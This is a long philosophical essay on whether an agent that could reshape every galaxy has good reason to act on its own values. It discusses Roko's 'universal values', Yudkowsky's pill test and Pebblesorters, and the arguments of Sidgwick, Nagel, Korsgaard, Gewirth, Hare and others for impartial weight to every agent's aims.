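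A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Invisible Frameworks* gives a similar example. A happiness maximizer can press a button that will give its future self free energy. It presses, because its future self will use the energy to make people happy. A happiness minimizer offered the same button, with the energy still going to the maximizer, would leave it alone. Another commenter answered with two switches, A and B. If we treat the payoffs as amounts of happiness, they look like this:

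| | Leave B | Flip B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave A | +1 | −1 |
| Flip A | +3 | −3 |

If the maximizer controls both switches, it flips A, leaves B, and gets +3. If the minimizer controls both, it flips A and B and gets −3. Both agents flip A because this makes the choice about B more powerful, so flipping A looks like one of Roko's universal values. Now suppose the minimizer controls A and the maximizer controls B. The maximizer will leave B alone whatever happens, so the minimizer can only choose between +1 and +3, and it leaves A alone to get +1.

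Flipping A is useful to an agent that will make the next choice itself or trusts whoever will. Nearly every agent wants power for itself and its friends, so power can't be a neutral value that opposed agents might agree on.

An agent that adopted Roko's values might even be more dangerous to its rivals. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that almost any agent could gain by destroying all agents with different goals, so Roko's rule would make their destruction good in itself. Another replied that living things rarely try this, because it takes a lot of resources and they have more productive ways to spend their time. That reply is less reassuring when the agent can already decide what happens to every galaxy.

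### Whether the argument proves too much

None of the five steps mentions the universe's size, so the argument applies to small acts too. Suppose a woman plants roses in her front garden, and her neighbour prefers nettles. Her love of roses is one taste among many. Nothing outside her selects it, and the neighbour can say "But I like nettles" as easily as she can say "But I like roses." If the argument is sound, she has no reason to plant her roses. A doctor would also have no reason to set a broken leg, since a sadist could defend leaving it broken in the same way.

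The critic could accept this and say that nobody ever has a reason to act on a value. But then filling the galaxies is no more arbitrary than planting roses, so the critic can no longer single out ambition as unreasonable.

A better answer is that we need stronger reasons when more is at stake. We let people plant what they like because little depends on it. That seems sensible, but it matters who has something at stake. If only the agent does, higher stakes give it more reason to choose carefully, and also more reason to choose what it wants. If other people do, the agent needs a stronger justification because of their interests, and it would owe them one however it came by its values.

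The same difficulty arises if many agents divide the work. Suppose a billion agents with the same values each settle one galaxy. Together they produce what a single agent settling all billion galaxies would have produced, though none of them has a universe-wide ambition. Their values are exactly as arbitrary as the single agent's, so if we object more to the single agent, we must be objecting to something other than arbitrariness, such as the concentration of power.

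Leaving the galaxies alone isn't neutral, though the critic may call it the safe course because it imposes nothing. A classical utilitarian would consider dark galaxies a disaster because they contain no happiness, while a negative utilitarian would want them because they contain no suffering. A utility function assigns a number to the outcome of doing nothing, as it does to every other outcome. An outcome would be neutral in the sense the critic needs only if every agent liked it exactly as much as the alternatives, which is impossible if anyone cares which one happens.

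Giving all possible values equal weight, in an attempt to be fair to them, doesn't favour inaction either. Every possible utility function *u* has an opposite, −*u*, and the two cancel out for any outcome *x*, since *u*(*x*) + (−*u*(*x*)) = 0. When we pair off all the possible functions in this way, every outcome gets the same total score, so we have no reason to prefer one over another. To get a preference, we would have to leave some values out or give them less weight, and we would need a reason for doing that.

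The critic can still say that leaving a galaxy alone is different from imposing darkness on it. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to benefit them, and they may be right. But that is a moral view, and classical utilitarians reject it. Someone who relies on it to justify leaving the galaxies alone is acting on a value, and all five steps of the original argument apply to that value too.

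### What would make scale matter

Suppose the only agent in the universe wants to arrange the stars in spirals, and there will never be another agent unless it creates one. The five-step argument applies fully to this agent, since its love of spirals is as arbitrary as any other ambition for the galaxies. But its ambition doesn't seem unreasonable, because there is nobody to whom it owes a justification. If the ambition becomes unreasonable when we add inhabitants who like their stars where they are, then their presence is what makes it unreasonable.

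The critic therefore needs a premise about something that grows with the agent's reach, and irreversibility is a plausible candidate. The woman can dig up her roses next spring, and a later owner can plant nettles. If an agent permanently decides how one galaxy is used, the others remain available to anyone who wants something different, but if it does this for every galaxy, later generations have nothing left to decide. A permanent choice is also more dangerous if the agent may be wrong about its own values. So even an agent that expects to fill the universe eventually has reason to go slowly or to keep part of it open.

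A more direct objection is that other agents have claims of their own. The neighbour who dislikes roses can look away or move house, but nobody can move away from an agent that controls the whole universe. As an agent's reach grows, it affects more people and leaves them fewer ways to escape. This objection doesn't depend on the agent's values being arbitrary. Even if spirals were objectively the best arrangement of stars, the inhabitants might still have a right to be asked before the agent moved their sun.

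## The reply that an agent acts on what it values, not on the fact that it values it

An agent that wants to fill the galaxies so that people will flourish may never think about its own values. The critic assumes that the agent wants this because its values are its own. If its reason is instead that people would flourish, the objection "These values are merely yours" doesn't address that reason.

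Yudkowsky defended this reply in several essays in the summer of 2008. In *The Meaning of Right*, he imagines a train heading for a child on the tracks. You can press a button that pulls a string that flips a switch that stops the train. You take each step for the sake of the next, and the chain of reasons ends with the child's life, which most people value for its own sake. Someone could add that the child might become a great scientist, but then we could ask why that matters.

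None of these answers refers to what you want. A drug that made you stop caring about the child would also remove your unsatisfied want, but nobody who cares about the child would think the drug was as good as the button.

In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky concludes that we have to start with some of our present values and use them to criticize the others. The critic may say that we should set all our values aside first and then work out which are worth having. Yudkowsky once tried something like this. He believed he knew nothing about morality, and thought it might even require the extermination of the human species. He hoped that a superintelligent machine would find the answer, but he had no idea what would make an answer correct, so he couldn't have told the machine what to look for. He compares his younger self to someone who believes that beavers are pure white, live in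 deserts and weigh 300 pounds. As the philosopher Donald Davidson observed, that person has no beliefs about beavers, true or false.

Yudkowsky contrasted our moral intuitions with a stone tablet inscribed "Thou shalt murder" without any justification. A commenter on the essay objected that the two were equally arbitrary, since we find one in our DNA and the other on a tablet. Yudkowsky has a good case that moral thinking must start somewhere, but that doesn't make our starting point special by a shared standard.

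### The Pebblesorters' mistakes

In Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), a people called the Pebblesorters eat, mate and work only so that they can make correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. They have never worked out that the correct heap sizes are the prime numbers.

The Pebblesorters still make mistakes. A leader called Biko once declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries, educated Pebblesorters came to feel that 91 (7 × 13) was wrong, and they scattered even Biko's original heap. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19. This was a good argument, since 19 × 103 = 1,957, and even the philosopher's own country reluctantly agreed to stop building such heaps.

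A school of Heap Relativists claims that opinions about heaps only change with fashion. They are wrong about 91, which is divisible by 13 whatever anyone thinks. Other Pebblesorters mistakenly assume that any sufficiently intelligent artificial mind would see which heaps are correct and therefore want to build them. One reader of the story pointed out that such a mind could easily tell that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes. But it might have no interest in making prime heaps, just as a human can factor 1,957 without wanting to sort pebbles.

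The Pebblesorters can therefore reason, discover errors and improve by their own standard without sharing ours. They don't argue that a heap is correct because Pebblesorters like it. If somebody asks what is wrong with a heap of 91, it is a better answer to say that 91 is divisible by 13 than to say that Pebblesorters don't like the heap.

Yudkowsky thinks humans and Pebblesorters aren't disagreeing, because a disagreement needs one question that the two sides answer differently. A human who understands what the Pebblesorters mean by "correct" will agree that a heap of 91 pebbles is incorrect. A Pebblesorter who understands what humans mean by "right" will likewise agree that it is right to save the child, but won't be moved to do it unless the child can help with the heaps.

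### Why Yudkowsky refuses to say "right for humans"

Yudkowsky puts a prefix on the Pebblesorters' "p-ought" but leaves the human "ought" plain. In *No License To Be Human* (20 August 2008), he resists adding a matching prefix on the human side and saying that saving a child is "h-right", or right for humans. He doesn't think that being human licenses anyone to do anything.

His reason is easier to see if we treat "right" as a function, a rule that turns an input into an answer. A two-place function would take a judge and an event as inputs. For the child's rescue, the answer would be "right" if the judge were a human, but might be "pointless" if the judge were a Pebblesorter. Many people think about taste this way, where we have to know who is eating before we can say whether the anchovies are delicious.

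Yudkowsky's "right" is a one-place function, which takes only the event as input. Its output depends on whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether justice was done, and many other things that nobody could list in full, but not on who is judging. "Right for humans" sounds like the two-place function with "human" filled in as the judge, under which murder would become right for humans if they came to enjoy it.

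The word "right" works like the word "metre", which French officials once defined as the length of a particular platinum bar. If the bar had stretched, it would have become longer than a metre, and every room in France would have stayed the same size. The bar explains how "metre" got its meaning, but someone who needs two metres of cloth for a curtain wants to cover a window and doesn't care about the bar. Similarly, human psychology explains why we use "right" for this function and not another. Philosophers call such a term a "rigid designator" because it refers to the same thing even in imagined worlds where people, or platinum bars, are different.

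Yudkowsky objects that the prefix in "h-right" encourages people to think they should save the child because they are human. The prefix would be harmless if "h-right" were just another name for the one-place function.

### The pill test

Yudkowsky tests his account by imagining that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He says that he might then kill them, but that it still wouldn't be right. The test is easier to apply to the galaxies if the pill makes him want to make paperclips instead.

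Suppose you control a galaxy and plan to fill it with flourishing people. Someone offers you a pill that will make you want only paperclips. If you take it, you will turn the galaxy into paperclips. Would your wanting paperclips make them worth making? The table shows how each outcome scores by your present values and by the values you would have after the pill.

| | Score by present values | Score by values after the pill |
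|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill, and people fill the galaxy | 100 | 0 |
| Take the pill, and paperclips fill the galaxy | 0 | 100 |

You choose before the pill has had any effect, so you use the first column and refuse. The second column correctly describes what you would think afterwards, including that you would turn down an antidote. But expecting to want paperclips isn't a reason to make them, just as expecting to be drunk by midnight isn't a reason to trust what you will think then.

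You would get what you wanted with or without the pill, and so score 100 either way, but that matters only to someone whose aim is to have satisfied wants, whatever those wants are. The two 100s are the top left and bottom right scores, which rate the outcomes by different values. Suppose your plan for the people has a 60% chance of success and scores 0 if it fails, while the paperclip plan would have a 99% chance. Someone who only wants to have satisfied wants would take the pill because they would compare 60 with 99, whereas you would refuse it because your current values score the paperclip plan at 0.

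Acting on your present values doesn't mean you must always protect them. Suppose a kidnapper will kill a billion people unless you swallow the pill. If you swallow it, he will lock you in a room where you can bend wire but can't hurt anyone. If you care enough about the billion people, swallowing the pill is the right choice by your present values.

The two sets of values can still be directly opposed. Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street considers a version of him whose preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday arrives he regrets having booked an agonizing operation for that day. Richard Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes her point that the man's earlier and later selves would effectively be at war, although he prefers another reading of Parfit's case. Similarly, if you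 learned that somebody was going to force the paperclip pill on you tonight, you would have good reason to spend the afternoon handing your galaxy over to someone you trusted.

The test would be much less attractive if it made every change of values look like poisoning. People do change their values for the better, and Yudkowsky's usual example is the abolition of slavery. His function therefore includes both his current values and the arguments that would sway him if he heard them. If an argument would persuade him that he has been treating someone unjustly, the injustice was wrong before he heard it. The pill changes his values without giving him an argument, so that change doesn't count as an improvement.

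A brilliant speech that changes people's minds by frightening them is a harder case. Yudkowsky says that what counts as an argument is also part of the function, so we have to use our present standards to decide whether the speech was more like an argument or a pill. We could be wrong about that too. The test therefore identifies the values we have to start from when judging a proposed change, but it doesn't guarantee that they are good.

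### "In the sense that it is ours"

In January 2009, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Value Is Fragile* asked whether human morality is better in some deep sense than that of the Kzinti, fictional aliens whose ideal world includes duels to the death and females without full intelligence. Another reader replied, "It is better in the sense that it is ours." This reader thought that respect for other agents' values, taken to the limit, defeats itself because some agents' values include disrespecting everyone else's. The reader concluded that at some point we have to be chauvinists or have no values at all.

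The commenter's claim that our values are better because they are ours differs from Yudkowsky's reply, though the two are easy to confuse because humans should stand by their values on either view. The commenter gives exactly the reason that the critic attacks, and a Kzin could give the same reason for its own values. The claim also gives the wrong verdict about the pill. After you took it, the love of paperclips would be yours, so paperclips would apparently be better. The commenter could say that only your current values count, which gives the right verdict about the pill but still makes ownership the reason. If a mother says she feeds her baby because feeding him is one of her current values, her answer is odd, even if it's true that she values it.

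Perhaps the commenter only meant to explain why some values move an agent and others don't. That explanation would be correct but trivial, since an agent is moved by its own values. The mother's love explains why she feeds the baby, but her concern is his hunger.

The two attitudes can lead to very different responses, as another comment in the same discussion shows. The commenter imagines God announcing that he has made a second, far more moral species, that its planet is about to be destroyed, and that it has his permission to invade Earth. The commenter would be the first to join the resistance, and asks who cares about moral superiority. Someone who followed Yudkowsky's function would have to care, and though they might still resist, they would first want to know how many would die on each side and whether there was room for both.

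### Blackburn and Gibbard

Academic philosophers had developed similar ideas before Yudkowsky, in a family of theories called expressivism. Expressivists explain moral judgments in terms of the states of mind they express, such as approval or a plan, rather than as reports of a special kind of moral fact. On this view, someone who says "Cruelty is wrong" is expressing opposition to cruelty, not reporting that they oppose it, which would be a remark about themselves.

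Simon Blackburn, who calls his version of expressivism quasi-realism, tries to show that an expressivist can still talk much as a moral realist does, about moral truth, moral mistakes, and things that would be wrong whatever we thought of them. For example, he treats the claim that kicking dogs would be fine if we all approved of it, which an expressivist may seem bound to accept, as a moral claim, and a bad one. Kicking a dog is wrong because of the pain to the dog. When we imagine a world in which everyone enjoys kicking dogs, we oppose the kicking there too, and we express that by saying it would still be wrong.

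This is very close to the pill test and leads to the same conclusion, but Blackburn and Yudkowsky explain that conclusion differently. Yudkowsky thinks "right" describes an event, as "prime" describes a number, and the description stays the same when our feelings change. For Blackburn, the word expresses an attitude, and we direct that attitude at the dog's pain in every world we consider, including those where we would have other attitudes.

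In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2007) says that thoughts about what we ought to do are like plans. Suppose he decides to help a man in need, although he will get nothing out of it. A complete biological account of Gibbard would include his conclusion that he ought to help and explain how he reached it, but it wouldn't include whether he was right. Gibbard doesn't find this mysterious, because he thinks the question was whether to help, and a description of someone facing that question doesn't answer it.

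Gibbard thinks that only some "oughts" are moral. In his view, to think an act is morally wrong is roughly to think that the person who did it should feel guilty and that other people should resent it. If you eat the piece of cake I was hoping for, I may briefly resent you, then realize that you had as much right to it as I did. I then judge that my resentment isn't warranted, which is rather like planning not to resent you. Pebblesorters who felt neither guilt nor resentment could still think about what to do, but they wouldn't have moral thoughts in this sense.

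Gibbard's account can also pass the pill test, because we can plan for situations we hope never to be in. You can plan now not to make paperclips even if you someday want nothing else. You would reject this plan after taking the pill, but that's no reason to drop it today.

The two accounts differ more clearly over whether humans and Pebblesorters disagree. Gibbard holds that we can agree or disagree with a plan, as we can with a belief. If humans plan to fill the galaxy with people and Pebblesorters plan to fill it with heaps, each side rejects the other's plan, so they disagree about what to do. Roko complains that both sides want to decide what happens to the same universe, and Gibbard's account fits that complaint better than Yudkowsky's does. But Gibbard's account doesn't help to end the war, because neither army can use science to find out whose plan is correct.

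### Relativism under another name

Roko complained that a Pebblesorter could make Yudkowsky's whole speech. It could even use the pill test, truthfully saying that a heap of 101 pebbles would still be correct if a pill made it love children. So if the reply shows that the human has a better reason for acting than "I want it," it shows the same for the Pebblesorter.

Many readers therefore suspect that Yudkowsky is a relativist who dislikes the label. Relativists usually hold that whether an act is right depends on the values of the person or society judging it, so no independent standard can settle a dispute between them. Yudkowsky rejects that for the reasons the pill test illustrates. An act doesn't become right when the judge's wants change, and a society that approves of slavery can be mistaken. But which function the word "right" refers to does depend on who is speaking. His view is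 still relative about the meaning of the word, though this is a less serious problem than relativity about the truth of moral claims. If "relativism" means that there is no standard every rational agent must accept, then his view is a kind of relativism, since he says himself that no moral argument would move a paperclip maximizer.

The problem is more serious between human beings. Suppose Bob opposes abortion, Jane defends it, and neither would change their mind even after hearing every relevant fact and argument. On Yudkowsky's account, they mean different things by "right" and so never really disagreed. This would astonish Bob and Jane, who think they are arguing about one question. It seems to be part of our idea of morality that two people can ask the same moral question and never agree on the answer.

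Yudkowsky answers that humans have similar minds, so there is reason to hope that most of our disputes have a common answer that neither side has found yet. If three people find a pie, all of them will probably think of taking a third each. If one is a psychopath who insists on the whole pie, Yudkowsky says, fairness still means a third each, whatever the psychopath thinks. But Yudkowsky allows that people's values may not fully overlap.

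The opening case depends on whether the agent and its critic would agree about dark galaxies after enough facts and arguments. If they would, at least one of them is mistaken now, and a long conversation would be better than a conquest. If they would never agree, then on Yudkowsky's account they are in the position of humans and Pebblesorters, even though both may be human. No one knows which is true of classical and negative utilitarians, and an agent with the power to settle the matter by force might be too quick to decide that talking is useless.

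A related worry is that if "right" means whatever my own function picks out, it seems that my deepest values can't be wrong. Yudkowsky can reply that nobody knows their own function completely, so anyone may be wrong about what they value most deeply. That leaves much room for humility, but on this view someone who understood their deepest values perfectly couldn't be mistaken about what matters.

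Carlsmith makes a similar point against people who give up on moral theory and trust their gut. He observes that slaveholders could have said the same, and that anti-realists still have to explain what makes such a policy wrong. On Yudkowsky's account, we can say that slavery was wrong by our function, whatever the slaveholders thought. We can also say that they were wrong by their own function, but only if some argument would have persuaded them. Such an argument probably existed for many slaveholders, but it would be reckless to assume that one exists for everyone.

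### The coherent Caligula

Street defends anti-realism with an example that rules out that hope. She imagines an "ideally coherent Caligula", a character she takes from Gibbard, named after the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He has all the facts, his values fit together perfectly, and he would endorse them after any amount of reflection.

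As a Humean constructivist, Street holds that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the values it already has. Walden explains that if nothing in your values bears on someone's suffering, this view gives no ground for saying you have a reason to ease it. It also implies that Caligula, who values torturing people, has good reason to do it and makes no mistake when he does. Kantian constructivists reply that anyone who values anything at all is already committed to some moral principles. If the Kantians are right, Caligula can't be as coherent as he seems.

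Many people regard Caligula as a decisive objection to Street's view. She accepts the result, partly because she thinks such a person would be far stranger than we first imagine. Human sadists have mixed motives and usually want other things too. On her view, everyone else also has excellent reasons to stop him.

Yudkowsky's account lets us call Caligula's tortures wrong without adding "for us". We mean that people suffer and die in them, which is true whatever Caligula wants. But Caligula can accept all of this and keep torturing people. Yudkowsky and Street would describe him differently, but neither could show him an error in his reasoning. Similarly, the agent with plans for the galaxies can't show its critic an error in the critic's reasoning unless the critic shares enough of its values.

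### With what authority?

Carlsmith thinks that anti-realist accounts of this kind may be missing something besides a proof that the torturer is mistaken. He imagines coming across bored men beating a homeless man for fun. He wants to tell them to stop, and he feels entitled to give that order. He doesn't feel that he would be reporting his preferences or advising them on how to satisfy theirs.

He borrows a distinction between command and counsel, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall takes from Thomas Hobbes. If someone is standing on your foot, you could counsel them that the world would be better, by their own standards, if they moved. You could also command them to get off your foot, which you normally have every right to do. If Bob is making a terrible mistake by refusing treatment for cancer, however, you can advise him and plead with him, but it's still his decision.

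This affects one popular way of answering Caligula. An acquaintance of Carlsmith's once argued that the Nazis had acted wrongly because they wouldn't have endorsed what they did if they had understood themselves better. She thought they really wanted a kind of security. Carlsmith says that even if that was true, it would be strange for our condemnation to depend on it. It would also turn "Stop" into advice, as if the main problem with the men in the alley were that they were bad at getting what they wanted.

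Yudkowsky's reply lets you give the men a much better reason to stop, which is that they are hurting someone. That is the right reason, and it doesn't depend on whose values are whose. But if the men don't care whether he is hurt, they can agree that they are hurting him and go on kicking him. You may still have good reason to pull them away. The reply shows that you can do so without contradicting yourself, but it doesn't give the men a justification they would be irrational to reject.

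Moral realism doesn't automatically supply the missing authority. Carlsmith supposes that there is one true set of values, under which everyone should maximize pleasure. If you then told the men that they were failing to maximize pleasure, you would be objectively correct, but you would still seem to be only giving them information. You would need something more to explain why they were bound to obey you, or why a utilitarian who happened to have the true values could order a paperclip maximizer to share them.

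Carlsmith looks for that authority in rules that agents with very different aims would all have reason to uphold, because the rules let each of them pursue those aims without constant fighting. He admits that this doesn't fully capture what he feels in the alley, but it would change what the agent in the opening case has to show. "People will flourish here" may be an excellent reason to settle an empty galaxy. But if the galaxy already has inhabitants who want to keep it as it is, the agent would also have to show that it has the right to decide for them, even if they accept that its reason is sincere.

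## Whether reason requires equal weight for every agent's aims

Some philosophers have tried to show that people like the men in Carlsmith's alley are reasoning badly as well as behaving badly, because anyone who treats their own aims as important is already committed to respecting everyone else's. If this is right, the agent's own commitments would oblige it to give the critic's wishes some weight, and perhaps equal weight, even if the critic never persuades it to like dark galaxies.

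Favoring one's own aims is hard to classify as any ordinary kind of mistake. In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, the philosopher Michael Smith describes several ways an action can fall short by the standards of reason alone. An agent may be wrong about the world, like a fish that swims to an empty spot where someone has made it look as if there is food. It may also respond badly to its evidence, satisfy a weak desire instead of a stronger one, or fail to use the self-control it has. As Smith points out, none of these standards seems to require or forbid wanting any particular thing for its own sake. An argument for impartiality must therefore add a new standard or show that an agent who favors its own aims violates one of these.

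### Sidgwick's egoist

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, asks whether any argument could lead an egoist, who aims only at his own happiness, to aim at everyone's. The answer depends on whether the egoist claims that his happiness is good "from the point of view of the Universe", perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. If he does, he has to accept that happiness is worth promoting whoever enjoys it, since from that point of view his own can't be a more important part of the good than anyone else's equal happiness.

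The argument against the egoist depends on his making a claim about the universe, and he can decline to make it. If he says only that his happiness is the ultimate end for him, Sidgwick sees no way to argue him out of it. A utilitarian can still show him that helping others will often make him happier, but that only gives him a new means to the same end. Sidgwick thinks it would be contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and he doesn't see how to prove that it shouldn't affect what a person ultimately aims at. He believes that he ought to promote everyone's happiness, but also that it would be irrational to sacrifice his own, so he thinks morality can't be completely rational unless someone shows that the two never conflict.

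Sidgwick also argued that if it makes sense to ask "Why should I give up my happiness for someone else's?", it makes sense to ask "Why should I give up a pleasure now for a greater one later?" An egoist who dismisses other people's feelings because they aren't his may have trouble explaining why he must care about feelings he doesn't have yet. But he doesn't have to become impartial between people, since he could respond by caring less about his own future.

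In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore calls Sidgwick's conclusion that egoism is rational absurd, and complains that Sidgwick never defines phrases such as "the ultimate rational end for himself". Moore held that if my happiness is good at all, everyone has as much reason to want it as I do. But the idea of a reason that belongs to one person seems clear. Two candidates for a job each have a reason to want it, and an onlooker can understand both reasons without wanting either candidate to succeed. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, because they refer back to the person who has them ("*I* would get the job"). An agent-neutral reason applies to everyone. If someone's pain is a reason for anybody to relieve it, that reason is agent-neutral.

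The agent's claim that its values are special is ambiguous in the same way as the egoist's. If the agent means that they are special by a common standard, it has to explain why they would still rank highest if somebody else held them. Sidgwick's argument does not apply if the agent means only that they are special by its own standard.

Even in the first case, Sidgwick's argument gives the critic only limited support, because it is about people's happiness, which isn't the same as their aims. A classical utilitarian who wants to fill the galaxies already counts everyone's happiness equally, including the critic's. The critic's wish for dark galaxies matters only because disappointment is unpleasant. Taking the point of view of the universe may even lead someone to have ambitions for all of it.

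### Nagel and the stranger's pain

Thomas Nagel argued against egoism in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He defined a reason, in a passage that *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent Neutral Relative Distinction* quotes, as a description *R* such that, if *R* is true of some event, any person *x* has at least some reason to promote that event. Suppose the event is my taking an aspirin. If *R* is "this would relieve somebody's headache", everyone has a reason to want me to take it. If *R* is "this would relieve *x*'s headache", only I have one. Egoists rely on descriptions of the second kind, and Nagel wanted to show that these can't provide reasons on their own.

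Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, explains the central idea with the question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger. If a stranger tormented him, he would resent it as well as dislike it, and his resentment would include the thought that his dislike gave the tormentor a reason to stop. But to the tormentor, he would be just another person. So he must think that a person's suffering gives even strangers a reason to stop causing it, which means he now has that reason to stop tormenting his own victim.

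This example rests on the premise that I can think of myself as "I", or from outside, as one person among others who are equally real. Nagel thought that if I accept a justification for relieving my pain when I think of it as mine, I must still accept it when I think of it as that person's pain. Otherwise I am what he called a practical solipsist. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, he concluded that anything with genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it, for one another as well as for themselves.

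The egoist can agree that he is one person among others and still deny that he must give everyone's aims equal weight. A job candidate can describe herself from outside as candidate number seven and still believe that number seven has a reason to want the job. But it is a reason for number seven, and the interviewers can understand it without having it themselves. The appeal to resentment is also less useful against an agent that doesn't resent anything. If somebody sets fire to a paperclip factory, a paperclip maximizer will try to put the fire out, but it needn't think the arsonist had a reason not to light it.

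Nagel himself gave up much of the argument. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he says the argument shows only that there is an agent-neutral reason corresponding to every agent-relative one, and that the agent-relative reason may keep some force of its own. A person could then agree that other people's aims count and still give extra weight to his own. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel had also decided that some agent-relative reasons have no corresponding agent-neutral reason. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it, but his wish doesn't give anyone else a reason to help him.

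Nagel continued to think that pain is different. He imagines a hospital patient with severe burns who understands why his own pain is a reason for him to take a painkiller, but asks how his neighbour's pain could be a reason for him to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful. Most people will agree. But Nagel claims only that nobody should find the patient's belief credible, not that it is contradictory. So he is using a broader notion of unreasonableness than decision theorists do, and a paperclip maximizer could fully understand his argument without accepting that notion.

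Korsgaard gives an example of an aim that is hard to treat as everyone's business: wanting her statue to stand on campus after her death. If her wish by itself gave everyone a reason to put the statue up, she would control how the campus looks even after she died. An agent that wants the stars arranged in spirals is asking for much the same thing on a larger scale. An agent that wants the galaxies full of happy people has a better case, because Nagel counts pleasure as good whoever has it. He also counts pain as bad whoever has it, which is what the negative utilitarian cares about. That agent and the negative utilitarian could both accept everything Nagel says and still disagree about how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

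Korsgaard thinks most ambitions are less private than Nagel suggests. If she hopes to write a book on Kant's ethics so good that every ethics class will require it, she thinks someone should write such a book, and she wants to be the one who does. The second part is about her, but it doesn't give her a reason to stop a colleague from writing the book first. We can test the agent in the opening case the same way. If it wouldn't step aside for another agent that was about to fill the galaxies with happy people and would do it just as well, it cares about something besides those people.

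Korsgaard herself thinks we should help others pursue their aims out of respect for them, rather than because we judge the aims valuable. She also denies that we can add up reasons belonging to different people, so she doesn't support a total in which every aim gets equal weight. But her account begins with people who see one another as fellow human beings, and a paperclip maximizer may see people mainly as raw material.

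Making every reason agent-neutral could even remove a protection that the critic needs. Korsgaard discusses Bernard Williams's case in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty people, and their captain offers to spare nineteen if a visitor called Jim will kill one. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should obviously shoot. Many people hesitate, apparently because they think Jim has a reason of his own not to kill anyone. An agent with a similar reason might refuse to seize an inhabited galaxy even if more people would benefit than suffer.

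### Gewirth's argument from action

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to start from something that no agent can decline to accept. Sidgwick's egoist can keep quiet about the universe, but he can't act without a purpose. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. I am acting for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and a basic level of well-being to pursue them.
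3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So other people must not interfere with my freedom and well-being. In other words, I have a right to them.
5. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every other agent with purposes has it too.

A tyrant might try to avoid the last step by saying he has the right because he is a genius. Gewirth replies that the tyrant must then admit he would have no right to freedom if he were stupid, even though he would need it just as much. This is a good reply to anyone who has already claimed a right.

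The problem is in an earlier step, from "I must have freedom" to "Other people must not interfere". Gewirth says that if I deny the second statement, I accept that other people may take my freedom away, and therefore that I may be without it, which contradicts the first.

A chess player can think "I must keep my queen" without thinking that her opponent would wrong her by taking it. She means that she needs the queen to win, and she can defend it while accepting that the rules allow her opponent to take it. In the same way, an agent can think "I need my freedom, and I'll fight anyone who tries to take it" without believing that anybody has a duty to leave it alone. If we apply this thought to every agent, each has a reason to defend their own freedom, but none has a reason to respect another's.

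An agent that lives among equals would often be foolish not to claim rights and grant them in return. But this is a reason of prudence, and it is weakest for an agent so powerful that nobody can threaten its freedom.

Gewirth's conclusion is also narrower than equal weight for everyone's aims. It would seriously restrict the agent by forbidding it to kill or enslave people who already live in a galaxy. But it protects only freedom and well-being, and a critic on Earth who wants empty galaxies to stay empty would still have both after the agent had filled them.

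### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare looked for the commitment in moral language. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he argued that someone who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is prescribing the same act for every situation of the same kind, including those in which it is done to them. In one of his examples, a man is thinking of sending his debtor to prison, but he also owes money to someone else. If he says he ought to imprison the debtor, he must be willing to let his own creditor do the same to him. He presumably isn't, so he has to take back the "ought". Likewise, an agent that says it ought to seize a galaxy from its inhabitants must accept the seizure in an imagined case where it is one of the inhabitants.

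Hare's argument doesn't affect someone who never makes moral judgments, because they have none to withdraw. A more disturbing case is the person Hare calls a fanatic, who makes a moral judgment, imagines being the victim, and still accepts it. Hare's example is a Nazi so devoted to his ideal that he would want the Nazis to kill him if he turned out to be Jewish. Hare thought very few people would keep such a position once they imagined it properly. The paperclip maximizer would keep its position easily, since it would want to be made into paperclips itself if that produced more of them than leaving it running.

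Hare returned to the problem in *Moral Thinking* (1981) with a stronger claim about imagination. He held that if I fully grasp how much a victim wants something to stop, I must now want it just as strongly to stop in the hypothetical case where I am the victim. Once I have done this for everyone, I can weigh their preferences with my own. A fanatic can therefore still impose his ideal, but only if he cares more about it than all his victims together care about escaping it. Suppose we can measure preferences on a single scale, and an agent wants to arrange the stars in spirals with a strength of 20, while ten inhabitants each want to leave them alone with a strength of 3. The inhabitants' preferences total 30, so the agent leaves the stars where they are. If its original preference had a strength of 40, it would move them, and Hare would have to agree that it should.

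Hare's claim about imagination is convincing for pain but less so for aims. When I imagine a heavy door closing on my hand, I now want someone to open it. But someone offered the paperclip pill can know exactly how much they would want paperclips after taking it, and still judge the result by their present values. The fanatic does the same when he imagines being his victim. We may admire the first person and loathe the second because of what each values, but they reason in the same way, so we can't use a rule about how to reason to condemn only the fanatic.

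### Jane's burger

The dispute came up again in 2013, in the comments under a Decision Theory FAQ on the forum LessWrong. The FAQ illustrated rational choice with an imagined woman, Jane, who chooses a burger. David Pearce, a philosopher who hopes to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, objected that Jane is irrational because she has discounted a cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. In *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his comments, he says that rationality means taking a God's-eye view and giving impartial weight to every perspective.

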